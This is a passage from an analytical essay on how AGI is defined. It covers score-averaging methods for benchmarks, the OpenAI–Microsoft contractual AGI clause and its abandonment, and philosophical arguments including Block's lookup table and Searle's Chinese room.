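However, the weights can't affect which systems count as AGI. A system with full marks on every ability scores 100 per cent whatever the weights, and a system that falls short on any ability scores less, as long as that ability has some weight. The same is true of the averaging method. These two choices affect only how far a system appears to be from AGI, while the list of tasks and the pass mark determine whether it counts as AGI.

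Researchers also disagree about what to test. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs and search tools as workarounds that can hide a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. A behaviourist, who cares only about the result, would side with Burnell's team. A functionalist could care whether a system remembers a fact or looks it up, but would then have to explain why a memory module inside the system counts and a searchable notebook outside it doesn't. A dualist could accept either score, because neither team requires consciousness.

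### Averaging and the missing memory

Suppose a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another. There are three common ways to average the two:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (90 + 10) / 2 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | √(90 × 10) | 30 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/90 + 1/10) | 18 |

A system that scores 45 on both abilities gets 45 under every rule. It ranks below the uneven system under the arithmetic mean and above it under the other two rules.

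The right rule depends on how real tasks use the abilities. Suppose the scores are chances of success. If half of all tasks need only the first ability and half need only the second, the uneven system will complete 50 per cent of them. If every task needs both, one after the other, it will complete 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent, while the even system will complete about 20 per cent. Researchers can investigate how often tasks need several abilities once they have agreed which tasks to count.

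Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. This comparison is an argument against averaging the ten scores, because an engine with nine perfect parts and no fuel pump doesn't deliver 90 per cent of its power. They acknowledge that a system that scored 90 per cent but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

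Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every area, so great strength in one should not make up for failure in another. Using the same ten scores, Fourati gets these results:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 24% |

The combined measure comes from a family of averages. Each is calculated by raising every score to a power p, taking the ordinary mean and then taking the p-th root. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1.

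The 16 per cent partly reflects a technical decision. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make the whole result zero. To prevent this, Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. As fractions of full marks, the ten scores then multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.000000009

and the tenth root of that is 0.157, or 16 per cent. A different replacement for zero gives a different result:

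| Replacement for the zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One in a hundred million | 10% |
| One in a million | 16% |
| One in ten thousand | 25% |
| One in a hundred | 39% |

Fourati's formula gives the 10 per cent if one follows it exactly. It uses scores from 0 to 100, so a floor of 0.000001 is one hundred-millionth of full marks. The published 16 per cent requires scores from 0 to 1, which Fourati uses in an appendix.

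Setting the memory score at one in ten thousand instead of one in a million changes the overall result by nine points, though no memory test could distinguish the two. A model that improved from 0 to 1 per cent on memory storage would go from 16 to 39 per cent overall, but its users might not notice the difference. Returning to McGrew's single category for long-term memory has an even larger effect. GPT-5 would get 20 per cent for storage and retrieval together, so no ability would be at zero, and the geometric mean of the nine remaining abilities would be 55 per cent.

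The combined measure also depends on the floor and the range of p, though it is less sensitive. With a floor of 1 per cent, GPT-5 scores about 36 per cent instead of 24. With the original floor but only values of p between 0 and 1, it scores about 46 per cent.

Fourati also checks the measure against other tests. GPT-5's 24 per cent is fairly close to its 10 or 18 per cent (depending on the version) on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on a difficult reasoning benchmark. These matches are weak support for the measure, because a benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it. In another of Fourati's tables, the slightly newer GPT-5.1 gets 94 per cent on one mathematics competition and 1 per cent on a harder one, so one could find a benchmark to match almost any score.

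The same problem occurs within each ability. GPT-5's 70 per cent for reasoning is an arithmetic mean of its scores on five skills, including a zero for adapting to an unstated rule. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean would give 19 per cent with the original weights and about 5 per cent with equal ones. Anyone who objects to averaging across abilities has the same reason to object to averaging within them, and the narrower skills could be divided further.

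### A century of test data

Hendrycks and colleagues took most of their list from research on people that began long before anyone argued about AGI, rather than drawing it up to suit a verdict about AI. Aguilera Briones regards this as an advantage, because nobody can drop an ability after a model fails at it without openly revising the definition. Someone free to choose any tasks could choose the ones a favourite model does well.

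The list isn't arbitrary, because the test data support dividing human abilities roughly as the theory does. But the data don't support equal weights, since some broad abilities are more closely related to g than others, and they don't imply that anyone should average the abilities or set the threshold for AGI at 100 per cent. Aguilera Briones likewise separates the theory from the later decisions about weights, totals and how to adapt human tests for machines.

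Like g, the groupings come from differences between people, so they can't include an ability that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly every adult can keep track of who is speaking or pursue the same goal for a month, so designers of intelligence tests have little reason to test for these abilities. The list could therefore leave out something that all people have and a machine lacks.

The human groupings may not fit machines either. The theory treats hearing the separate sounds in a word and recognising speech as parts of one auditory ability. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for tasks such as judging whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. One model's results can't establish a pattern, but Ilić and Gignac's failure to fit a human-style hierarchy to AI models also suggests a mismatch.

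Personality tests provide a parallel. Psychologists usually find five main factors in people's answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier studies in which language models' answers did not show these factors, partly because the models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The tests measured something different in the models, or perhaps nothing stable. Ability tests are less vulnerable to this because a task such as a maze has a correct solution, which a model can't find just by agreeing.

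*Position* (2025) goes further and calls it an "ontological error" to treat AI scores on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits, because psychologists calibrated the tests on people. A child who can repeat eight digits can probably remember instructions well too, but a program may repeat eight million digits without being able to follow any instructions.

Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they only need a checklist. They define AGI by comparison with people, so they need to know what people can do, not whether the same abilities go together in machines. Reynolds accepts using the theory this way to make sure a set of tests doesn't consist of one familiar type of task. Burnell and colleagues take a similar view of their own list. They expect that some human abilities won't matter in machines and that machines will have some abilities that people lack.

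This reply works, but it limits what the score can show. As a checklist of ten abilities, the score measures how closely a machine's capabilities resemble an educated adult's. Showing that general intelligence is a natural kind in machines, or even a property-cluster kind, would require evidence that the abilities tend to occur together in machines too. Researchers could test this by measuring several hundred models on all the narrow skills. If the human groupings apply to machines, a model's score on one auditory task should predict its scores on other auditory tasks better than it predicts its scores in mathematics. The published scores cover only two models from one company, far too few for this test.

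## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft had to follow the definition of AGI in their contract, whereas a laboratory can ignore Hendrycks and colleagues' score. From 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the companies needed a rule for telling when AGI had arrived and someone to apply it. They changed the arrangement several times before giving it up in April 2026. The clause is the clearest case of AGI by fiat, because the definition's authority came from the companies' agreement to it.

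### From the Charter to the licence

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still purely a non-profit laboratory. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Little depended on this definition at first. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help that rival instead, but it left the details to later agreements.

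In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) said it needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Greg Brockman, one of the founders, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

The contract stayed secret until 2026, when it became an exhibit in a trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it runs to 36 pages and uses the Charter's definition almost word for word. Yet OpenAI's public announcement of the deal describes AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, like a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach. A machine could outperform people at most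 paid work without composing like Bach. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) used a looser description, AI "with the ability to outperform humans", which doesn't mention work.

In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when a system met the definition. Once they decided that a system was AGI, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover it. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called it unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but saw no legal obstacle. Later that month the board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days. By the end of the month only one of the six directors remained, so a largely different group now had the power to decide whether a system was AGI, although OpenAI's models had not changed.

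### The hundred-billion-dollar test

By then the companies had another test for AGI, based on profit. OpenAI's early investors had agreed to a cap on their returns, with any profits beyond it going to the non-profit. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total.

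Reports differ on how this test related to the old one. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says the profit test was added to the Charter's test, so a system had to pass both. A later article in The Decoder describes a separate category called "Sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board decided that a system was capable of earning the money, even if the system had not yet earned it. Microsoft had to approve the board's method for deciding this, which gave the company something close to a veto.

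The companies may have chosen the profit figure because people have more experience estimating profits than general intelligence. But profit is a poor measure of what a machine can do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 alone, largely from advertising, and this was not evidence that its search engine was generally intelligent.

Profits also depend on competition. If OpenAI alone had a machine that could do any office job, it could charge nearly as much as the wages of the workers it replaced. If five rivals had equally good machines, they would undercut one another until prices were close to the cost of running them, and perhaps none would ever make $100 billion. So whether a machine qualified as AGI could depend on how much competition its maker faced. The threshold also depended on OpenAI's promises to investors. The maximum promised to Microsoft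 was $92 billion in 2023 and later rose for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

### From a panel to a calendar

Microsoft wanted to remove the clause and OpenAI refused, according to Reuters' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft was worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In October 2025 they compromised by agreeing that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, the companies dropped this arrangement and agreed to new terms (OpenAI, 2026).

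| | If the panel verified AGI (October 2025 terms) | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Would end | Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Would end | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Would end (in 2030 at the latest) | No mention in the announcement |
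| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Would continue through 2032, even for AGI | Continues through 2032 |

The bottom row shows how much the clause had already changed. In 2019 it was meant to keep AGI from Microsoft. Under the October terms, Microsoft would have kept its licence to OpenAI's models even after the panel verified AGI, so the panel's decision would mainly have affected money, exclusivity and research secrets.

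When OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon in February 2026, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. The statement did not include the definition. Two months later the companies agreed that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Field points out in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that there was now no panel, nothing in the deal depended on AGI any longer, and OpenAI might never have to announce it. OpenAI was also losing interest in the term more generally. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published that April put less emphasis on a future AGI than the 2018 Charter had.

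The companies had replaced a judgment about whether AGI had been achieved with a fixed date, 2030, which can be confirmed without a panel of experts. Legislators do something similar when they set a legal age of eighteen instead of requiring an assessment of maturity.

### What a declaration could create

In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle extends his account of money to all the facts that people create by agreement. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C", as when a printed note (X) counts as five dollars (Y) in the United States (C). He calls these institutional facts and contrasts them with brute facts, such as a mountain's height, which would exist without any institutions. In one of his examples, a tribe builds a wall around its territory, which at first keeps people in and out because it is hard to climb. The wall slowly crumbles to a line of stones, but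 the line still keeps people in and out because everyone treats it as the boundary.

In the 2019 contract, X was a system that OpenAI's board judged to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Y was AGI, and C was the licence. A declaration of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's rights, and a later one verified by the panel would have ended OpenAI's payments. But neither declaring AGI nor refusing to declare it could have changed what a system was able to do, just as agreement could not make the line of stones hard to climb.

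The board could still have been wrong. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a scorer's ruling in a game can be final without being infallible. A goal stands if the referee awards it, but the rule is about whether the ball crossed the line, which the referee can misjudge. Similarly, the contract gave some people the final decision about AGI, but they had to base it on what a system could do.

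The technology writer M.G. Siegler asked who would be on the 2025 panel, whose members the companies had not announced, and how it could define AGI when nobody else could. If the contract supplied the definition, the panel only had to apply it. But if the panel had to apply the Charter's wording, it would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant, even with complete information about what a system could do.

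Suppose an economy has 40 office workers who earn $100,000 a year each and 60 manual workers who earn $40,000 each, and a new system outperforms all the office workers but none of the manual workers. The system is not AGI if work is counted by workers, because it outperforms humans at only 40 per cent of the work, but it is AGI if work is counted by wages, because office workers earn $4 million of the $6.4 million total, or 62.5 per cent. If employers then adopt the system and the price of office work falls by 90 per cent, while the amount of work stays the same, office work is worth $0.4 million out of $2.8 million, or 14 per cent. The system no longer counts as AGI by either method, although it is as capable as before.

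The panel could have tested how well the system did each kind of work, but it would have had to choose whether to count workers or wages, whether to use prices from before or after the system arrived, and whether to compare the system with average workers or the best. If the profit test also applied, the panel would have had to predict OpenAI's future market as well. Both tests concern results, so the panel wouldn't have needed a view of the mind, and a dualist and a behaviourist on it could have agreed.

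A verified declaration would have been a very good guide to who owed money to whom, but only as good as the tests behind it for predicting how the system would do on an unfamiliar task.

### Courts, orders and bills

In a complaint filed in San Francisco in February 2024, Musk asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. OpenAI had given that decision to its board. Musk relied partly on a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in the model. He dropped the suit that June, before any judge had ruled on the question. In a second suit, he claimed that OpenAI could not legally become a corporation without violating its founding purpose (Fortune, 2024). When the dispute reached a jury in 2026, OpenAI argued in closing that Musk's donations had come without binding conditions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make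 Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have been a ruling about a licence. Courts often classify things for a legal purpose without claiming to settle what they are. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables under the tariff law of the time, so importers had to pay duty on them, although the court accepted that botanists call them fruit. A judge could likewise have asked what OpenAI and Microsoft meant by AGI in 2019 without asking whether AGI is a natural kind.

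On 29 September 2026 a White House executive order instructed federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order changed the name but not the legal definition. That definition, which Congress adopted in 2020, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. An email spam filter arguably qualifies, so federal officials may now have to call it Super Intelligence. Outside government, people mostly use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, so an official who reads that superintelligence is dangerous will have to work out which meaning the writer intended.

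The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have much greater effects. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. If Reason is right, a company could break a law against superintelligence with a model that nobody considers superintelligent, because a prosecutor would only need to prove the model had the listed traits.

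The bill is still coherent, since legislators often ban the ingredients of a bomb as well as the bomb. But whether a trait leads to superintelligence is a factual question, which Congress can't settle by listing the trait in a bill. A statute also binds people who never agreed to its definition, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft had both agreed to theirs. Casar has since described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That would at least give inspectors an activity to look for.

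### Whether fiat is harmless

One could argue that this matters little, because the contract's definition of "AGI" can't mislead anyone if everyone knows that it means only what the parties decided. Contracts often define terms for their own purposes, such as "business day", and readers don't expect those definitions to explain what a day is.

But outsiders did not know what the parties had decided, because the text of the 2019 contract was secret for about seven years and the profit test came to light only through a leak. The same problem arose with Amazon's investment in February 2026. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) passed on a report that $35 billion of it could depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or going public. GeekWire then found in the official filings that two events would oblige Amazon to pay. One was a public listing,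 and the description of the other was blacked out. Altman said that OpenAI was no longer making deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", which does not rule out a payment that starts when OpenAI reaches AGI.

OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, so a verified declaration of AGI would have saved it $2 billion on every $10 billion of sales. The Wall Street Journal reported that the earlier contract prohibited Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. In 2025 a $10 billion investment from SoftBank depended on OpenAI and Microsoft reaching an agreement by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware reported that a source described the clause as "a negotiating chit" and compared it to mutually assured destruction. OpenAI could benefit from the clause without declaring AGI, because the possibility of a declaration was already useful in negotiations.

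OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so neither was a reliable judge of whether it had arrived. In 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed AGI milestones as benchmark hacking and suggested looking for 10 per cent growth in the world economy instead, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. He may have been sincere, and it is reasonable to care about economic growth, but that standard would also have kept Microsoft's rights in place for a long time. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and The Decoder noted the irony that the two companies then made a deal that depended on it.

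Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the organisations trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. The $100 billion test strongly supports the point about economic arrangements. The charge is less convincing against Hendrycks and colleagues' list, which comes mostly from older research on people. Hanna and Bender are more persuasive about the term's prestige. They say that it is meant to evoke something with awesome power, and that promises of AGI have helped to justify public support for data centres and limits on regulation. If the panel had approved a declaration in early 2026, newspapers would have reported that experts had confirmed the arrival of AGI, and few readers would have learned that the experts had been applying the terms of a private contract.

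Since April 2026, OpenAI's leaders have been able to use the term AGI without affecting what their company owes Microsoft. Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch* reports that Brockman ended a 3 September briefing on GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era", after saying that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. A year earlier, it would have mattered legally to Microsoft whether he was speaking for the board.

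## The lookup table, the Chinese room and the claim that AGI is already here

In February 2026, seven months before Brockman's briefing, four academics with no product to launch argued in a Nature commentary that AGI already existed. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen concluded that current AI systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". The philosophy blog Daily Nous quotes long passages from the commentary in its post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and several philosophers criticised the argument in the comments.

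Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made a similar claim in 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was weak by later standards but already general-purpose. Chen's group relies more on how people judge one another.

### Judging machines as people judge each other

The group informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. People are the standard example, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence even though it is better than anyone at arithmetic. The group accepts that any exact threshold between the two would be arbitrary, but thinks people can recognise clear cases without one.

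The main argument of Chen's group is that we should judge machines by the same kind of evidence we use to judge people. We infer that a colleague understands a problem from what she says and does, without looking inside her head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence adds up. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that the group sorts this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. The group judged that the best models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, which is more than we require before calling a person intelligent.

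Chen's group spends much of the commentary answering objections. Some critics say that general intelligence needs a body. The group replies that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that paralysis did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Other critics say that general intelligence needs goals of its own. The group responds with the example of the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Still others object that language models have no model of the world. According to the group, having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.

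Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the reply about bodies. When critics mention human tasks that involve movement, the group accuses them of anthropocentric bias, but its own definition is already anthropocentric because it defines general intelligence by what humans can do. Story grants that a disembodied alien might be intelligent, but it would not be generally intelligent by this definition, because it would lack motor control and perhaps other human abilities.

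Chen's group could answer that the definition covers only *cognitive* tasks, and only "almost all" of those. That would make the position consistent, but whether AGI is already here would then depend on what counts as cognitive. Finding the coffee in a stranger's kitchen takes perception, memory and planning as well as physical movement, which is why Goldfeder and colleagues cite Wozniak's coffee test against the commentary. They also call it circular to define generality in human terms and then hold up humans as the model of it.

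Another commenter, Will Conner, thinks the oracle does not answer the objection about goals. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on another philosophy blog, offers a reason. In an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so someone has to work out what is worth doing. If the user always does that, the generality belongs to the user. But a consultant who works only on her clients' questions doesn't seem less intelligent for it, although she could set her own goals if she chose. A different contributor replies that some models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after reaching a dead end. He suspects that companies withhold longer-term goals from their models because they want predictable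 products, which would make the lack of autonomy partly a business decision.

Kenny Easwaran thinks the important step comes earlier, when the group assumes that people have general intelligence. The commentary calls the view that people lack it coherent and interesting, but sets it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. That was a strange reason to give, since LeCun and Hassabis had argued about this question in public less than two months before. Chen told Johnson that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". If LeCun is right that people don't possess it, Chen's condition is never met, and the evidence could show at most that models match people. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that the answer to the group's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

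### Turing's test

The group's method goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Turing proposed asking whether a machine can pass this test instead of whether it can think. He treated passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. A machine might think so differently from a person that it failed, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

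Easwaran doubts that Turing would have shared the group's starting point. Turing had a precise notion of a universal computer, but it is unclear whether he would have applied it to intelligence, a word he uses only once in his paper after the title.

Machines now do very well at the Turing test. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that ChatGPT can easily write a sonnet, one of Turing's own examples, though the researchers still think something is missing. In a March 2025 experiment that Johnson describes, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. If each judge was choosing between one machine and one person, a perfect imitation would have scored about 50 per cent, so the higher score suggests that the judges had a mistaken idea of how people write.

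In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block criticizes the test partly for this dependence on judges, because whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible people are. His example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. It searched each message for key words such as "father" and returned a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

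So Block improves the definition before attacking it. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without mentioning judges or intelligence. Intelligence would then be the capacity to give sensible replies to any remark. A paralysed person has this capacity even if she can't use it. The definition also covers what the machine *would* have replied to questions nobody asked. This is probably the best definition of conversational intelligence a behaviourist can give.

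### A reply to every possible conversation

Block then describes a machine that meets the definition without thinking. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers goes through all of them and keeps those in which one side's contributions are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might use those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

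The machine stores the whole list of conversations. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues this way for an hour, giving a sensible reply to everything the judge types by only matching and copying text.

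Block concludes that the lookup table has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and wrote it down. He compares it to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only passing each one's moves to the other. So two systems could behave identically in every possible conversation even though one thinks and the other doesn't. If that is right, behaviourism about intelligence is false, because the difference lies in how each system produces its replies.

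A behaviourist can object that the machine stops answering when its hour is up. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for a longer test, and that people couldn't pass one lasting five hundred years either. The behaviourist might reply that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. Block agrees, but explaining why means appealing to memory, motivation and language processing, which are the kind of inner workings a behaviourist was supposed to do without.

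The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a further requirement, that an intelligent system must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This requirement also concerns what happens inside the machine, so it concedes Block's main point. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. That argument requires the machine to behave differently from an intelligent speaker at some point, but Block designed it not to, at least within the time limit.

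Tim Maudlin used the lookup table against Chen's group in February 2026. He argued that the group's opening definition misses the obvious objection that a big enough table could handle any task set and answered through a keyboard. He also rejected the accusation of bias. When we hear a person talk sensibly, part of our evidence is that we know she is a human being with an ordinary brain and no hidden telephone. Similarly, a shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations.

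Maudlin is right that a thing's origin is relevant evidence, but his two points bear on different parts of the commentary. The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates the metaphysical question of what machine intelligence would be from the epistemological question of how anyone could detect it. Behaviour could be excellent evidence of intelligence without being what intelligence is, just as a fever is evidence of an infection but not the infection itself. The table refutes the group's definition if that definition is meant as an account of what intelligence is, but it doesn't show that inferring intelligence from behaviour is unreliable in practice.

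The lookup table argument also doesn't refute definitions of AGI that mention only results. If a table could do most economically valuable work and were autonomous enough, it would meet the standard in OpenAI's Charter. It would also put as many people out of work as a machine that thought.

### The size of the table

No one could build such a table, and Block gives the numbers himself. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

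(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A more economical version would store only one reply to each thing the judge might say next. If the judge types half the sentences, it needs about (10^15)^50 = 10^750 entries, which is still hopeless. With one entry on every atom in the universe, the table could cope with five remarks from the judge but not with six.

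Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists claimed to say what "intelligence" means, and an imaginary counterexample can refute a claim about meaning. If someone defined a bachelor as an unmarried man under three metres tall, the definition would be wrong even though no man is that tall. Block also suggests ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English or adding some of ELIZA's tricks, but admits that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion in its size.

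His reply succeeds against the definition, but the impossibility of such a table still matters a great deal as evidence. Nothing in the actual universe can keep up a long and unpredictable conversation by using a table of ready-made replies. A language model that fits on a rack of computers has no room to store every reply, so it has to construct most of them from regularities it has learned.

Maudlin answers that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe, and he cites language models as an example. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen's group disagree about. The lookup table can't establish that they are unintelligent, because they don't work the way it does.

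Small tables are a more realistic worry. A published test may have only a few thousand questions, and a model can memorise the answers if they appear in its training data. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a consensus among philosophers that Block's machine is not intelligent, and suggests that GPT-4 may have achieved many of its feats in a similarly inefficient way. So the argument from size is much stronger for a long conversation on unexpected subjects than for a high score on a familiar exam.

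### Looking inside

A functionalist can agree with Block that the table is stupid. Functionalists hold that a state counts as a belief partly because of how it combines with other beliefs and desires. Suppose the judge mentions that her sister Ann is allergic to nuts, and later asks what to cook for Ann, whether to take her to a Thai restaurant and why Ann might carry an adrenaline injector. Someone who remembers the allergy uses that one piece of information in all three answers. The table's answers are just as good, but a programmer wrote each one in advance as a separate entry, so changing an entry would alter only one reply in one conversation. Nothing in the table plays the role of a belief that Ann is allergic to nuts.

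This difference also matters for prediction. When a person answers questions about Ann well, that is evidence that they can handle a new one, because they will use the same memory. The table's good answers are evidence that the programmers were careful, but they give no reason to expect a good reply to anything the programmers left out.

By that standard, the group's account of world models is too weak. The table can predict what would happen if a glass fell on a pillow instead of on concrete, so it would have a world model too. Whether a language model has a representation of the world that it uses in many different answers depends on its internals. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that GPT systems certainly build some representation of the world, although probably not quite as people do. A contributor to Leiter Reports lists later studies for and against this. He also cites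 research on "induction heads", parts of a network that continue a pattern by finding an earlier instance of it in the text, and work suggesting that models can plan before they answer. A functionalist should find such evidence more useful than another exam result, particularly when researchers alter part of a network and check whether the related answers change together.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also object that similar outputs can come from different processes. In one of the experiments they cite, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. When the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to stay confident. This is a real weakness, but it is also a difference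 in behaviour, so a test that scored confidence as well as verdicts would have detected it without anyone looking inside the models.

Block's lookup table undermines one defence of functionalism. Critics of functionalism imagine a robot controlled by a crowd of tiny people who imitate the organisation of a human mind. Some functionalists reply that the robot would still have a mind, because inner differences that never affect behaviour can't matter. The table shows that such differences can matter, so functionalists need a better reason to say the robot has a mind.

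Block says the table lacks "richness" of information processing, which he can't define exactly but suggests may involve general principles of learning and problem-solving. He doesn't think all intelligent beings must process information in the same way. If Martians talked, traded and published like us but processed information differently, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He therefore doubts that a single natural kind of processing underlies all intelligent behaviour. "Intelligence" might instead cover several kinds, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

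### The Chinese room

A functionalist who found the right organisation inside a language model would still have to answer Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle wrote about programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers conclude, without being told, that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could draw the same conclusion from stored information about restaurants. Supporters of "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

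Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he returns answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

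The rule book in the Chinese room can contain any program, including one organised exactly as a functionalist would like, so the argument applies much more widely than Block's. It is an argument against computationalism and against any version of functionalism on which the right program is enough for a mind.

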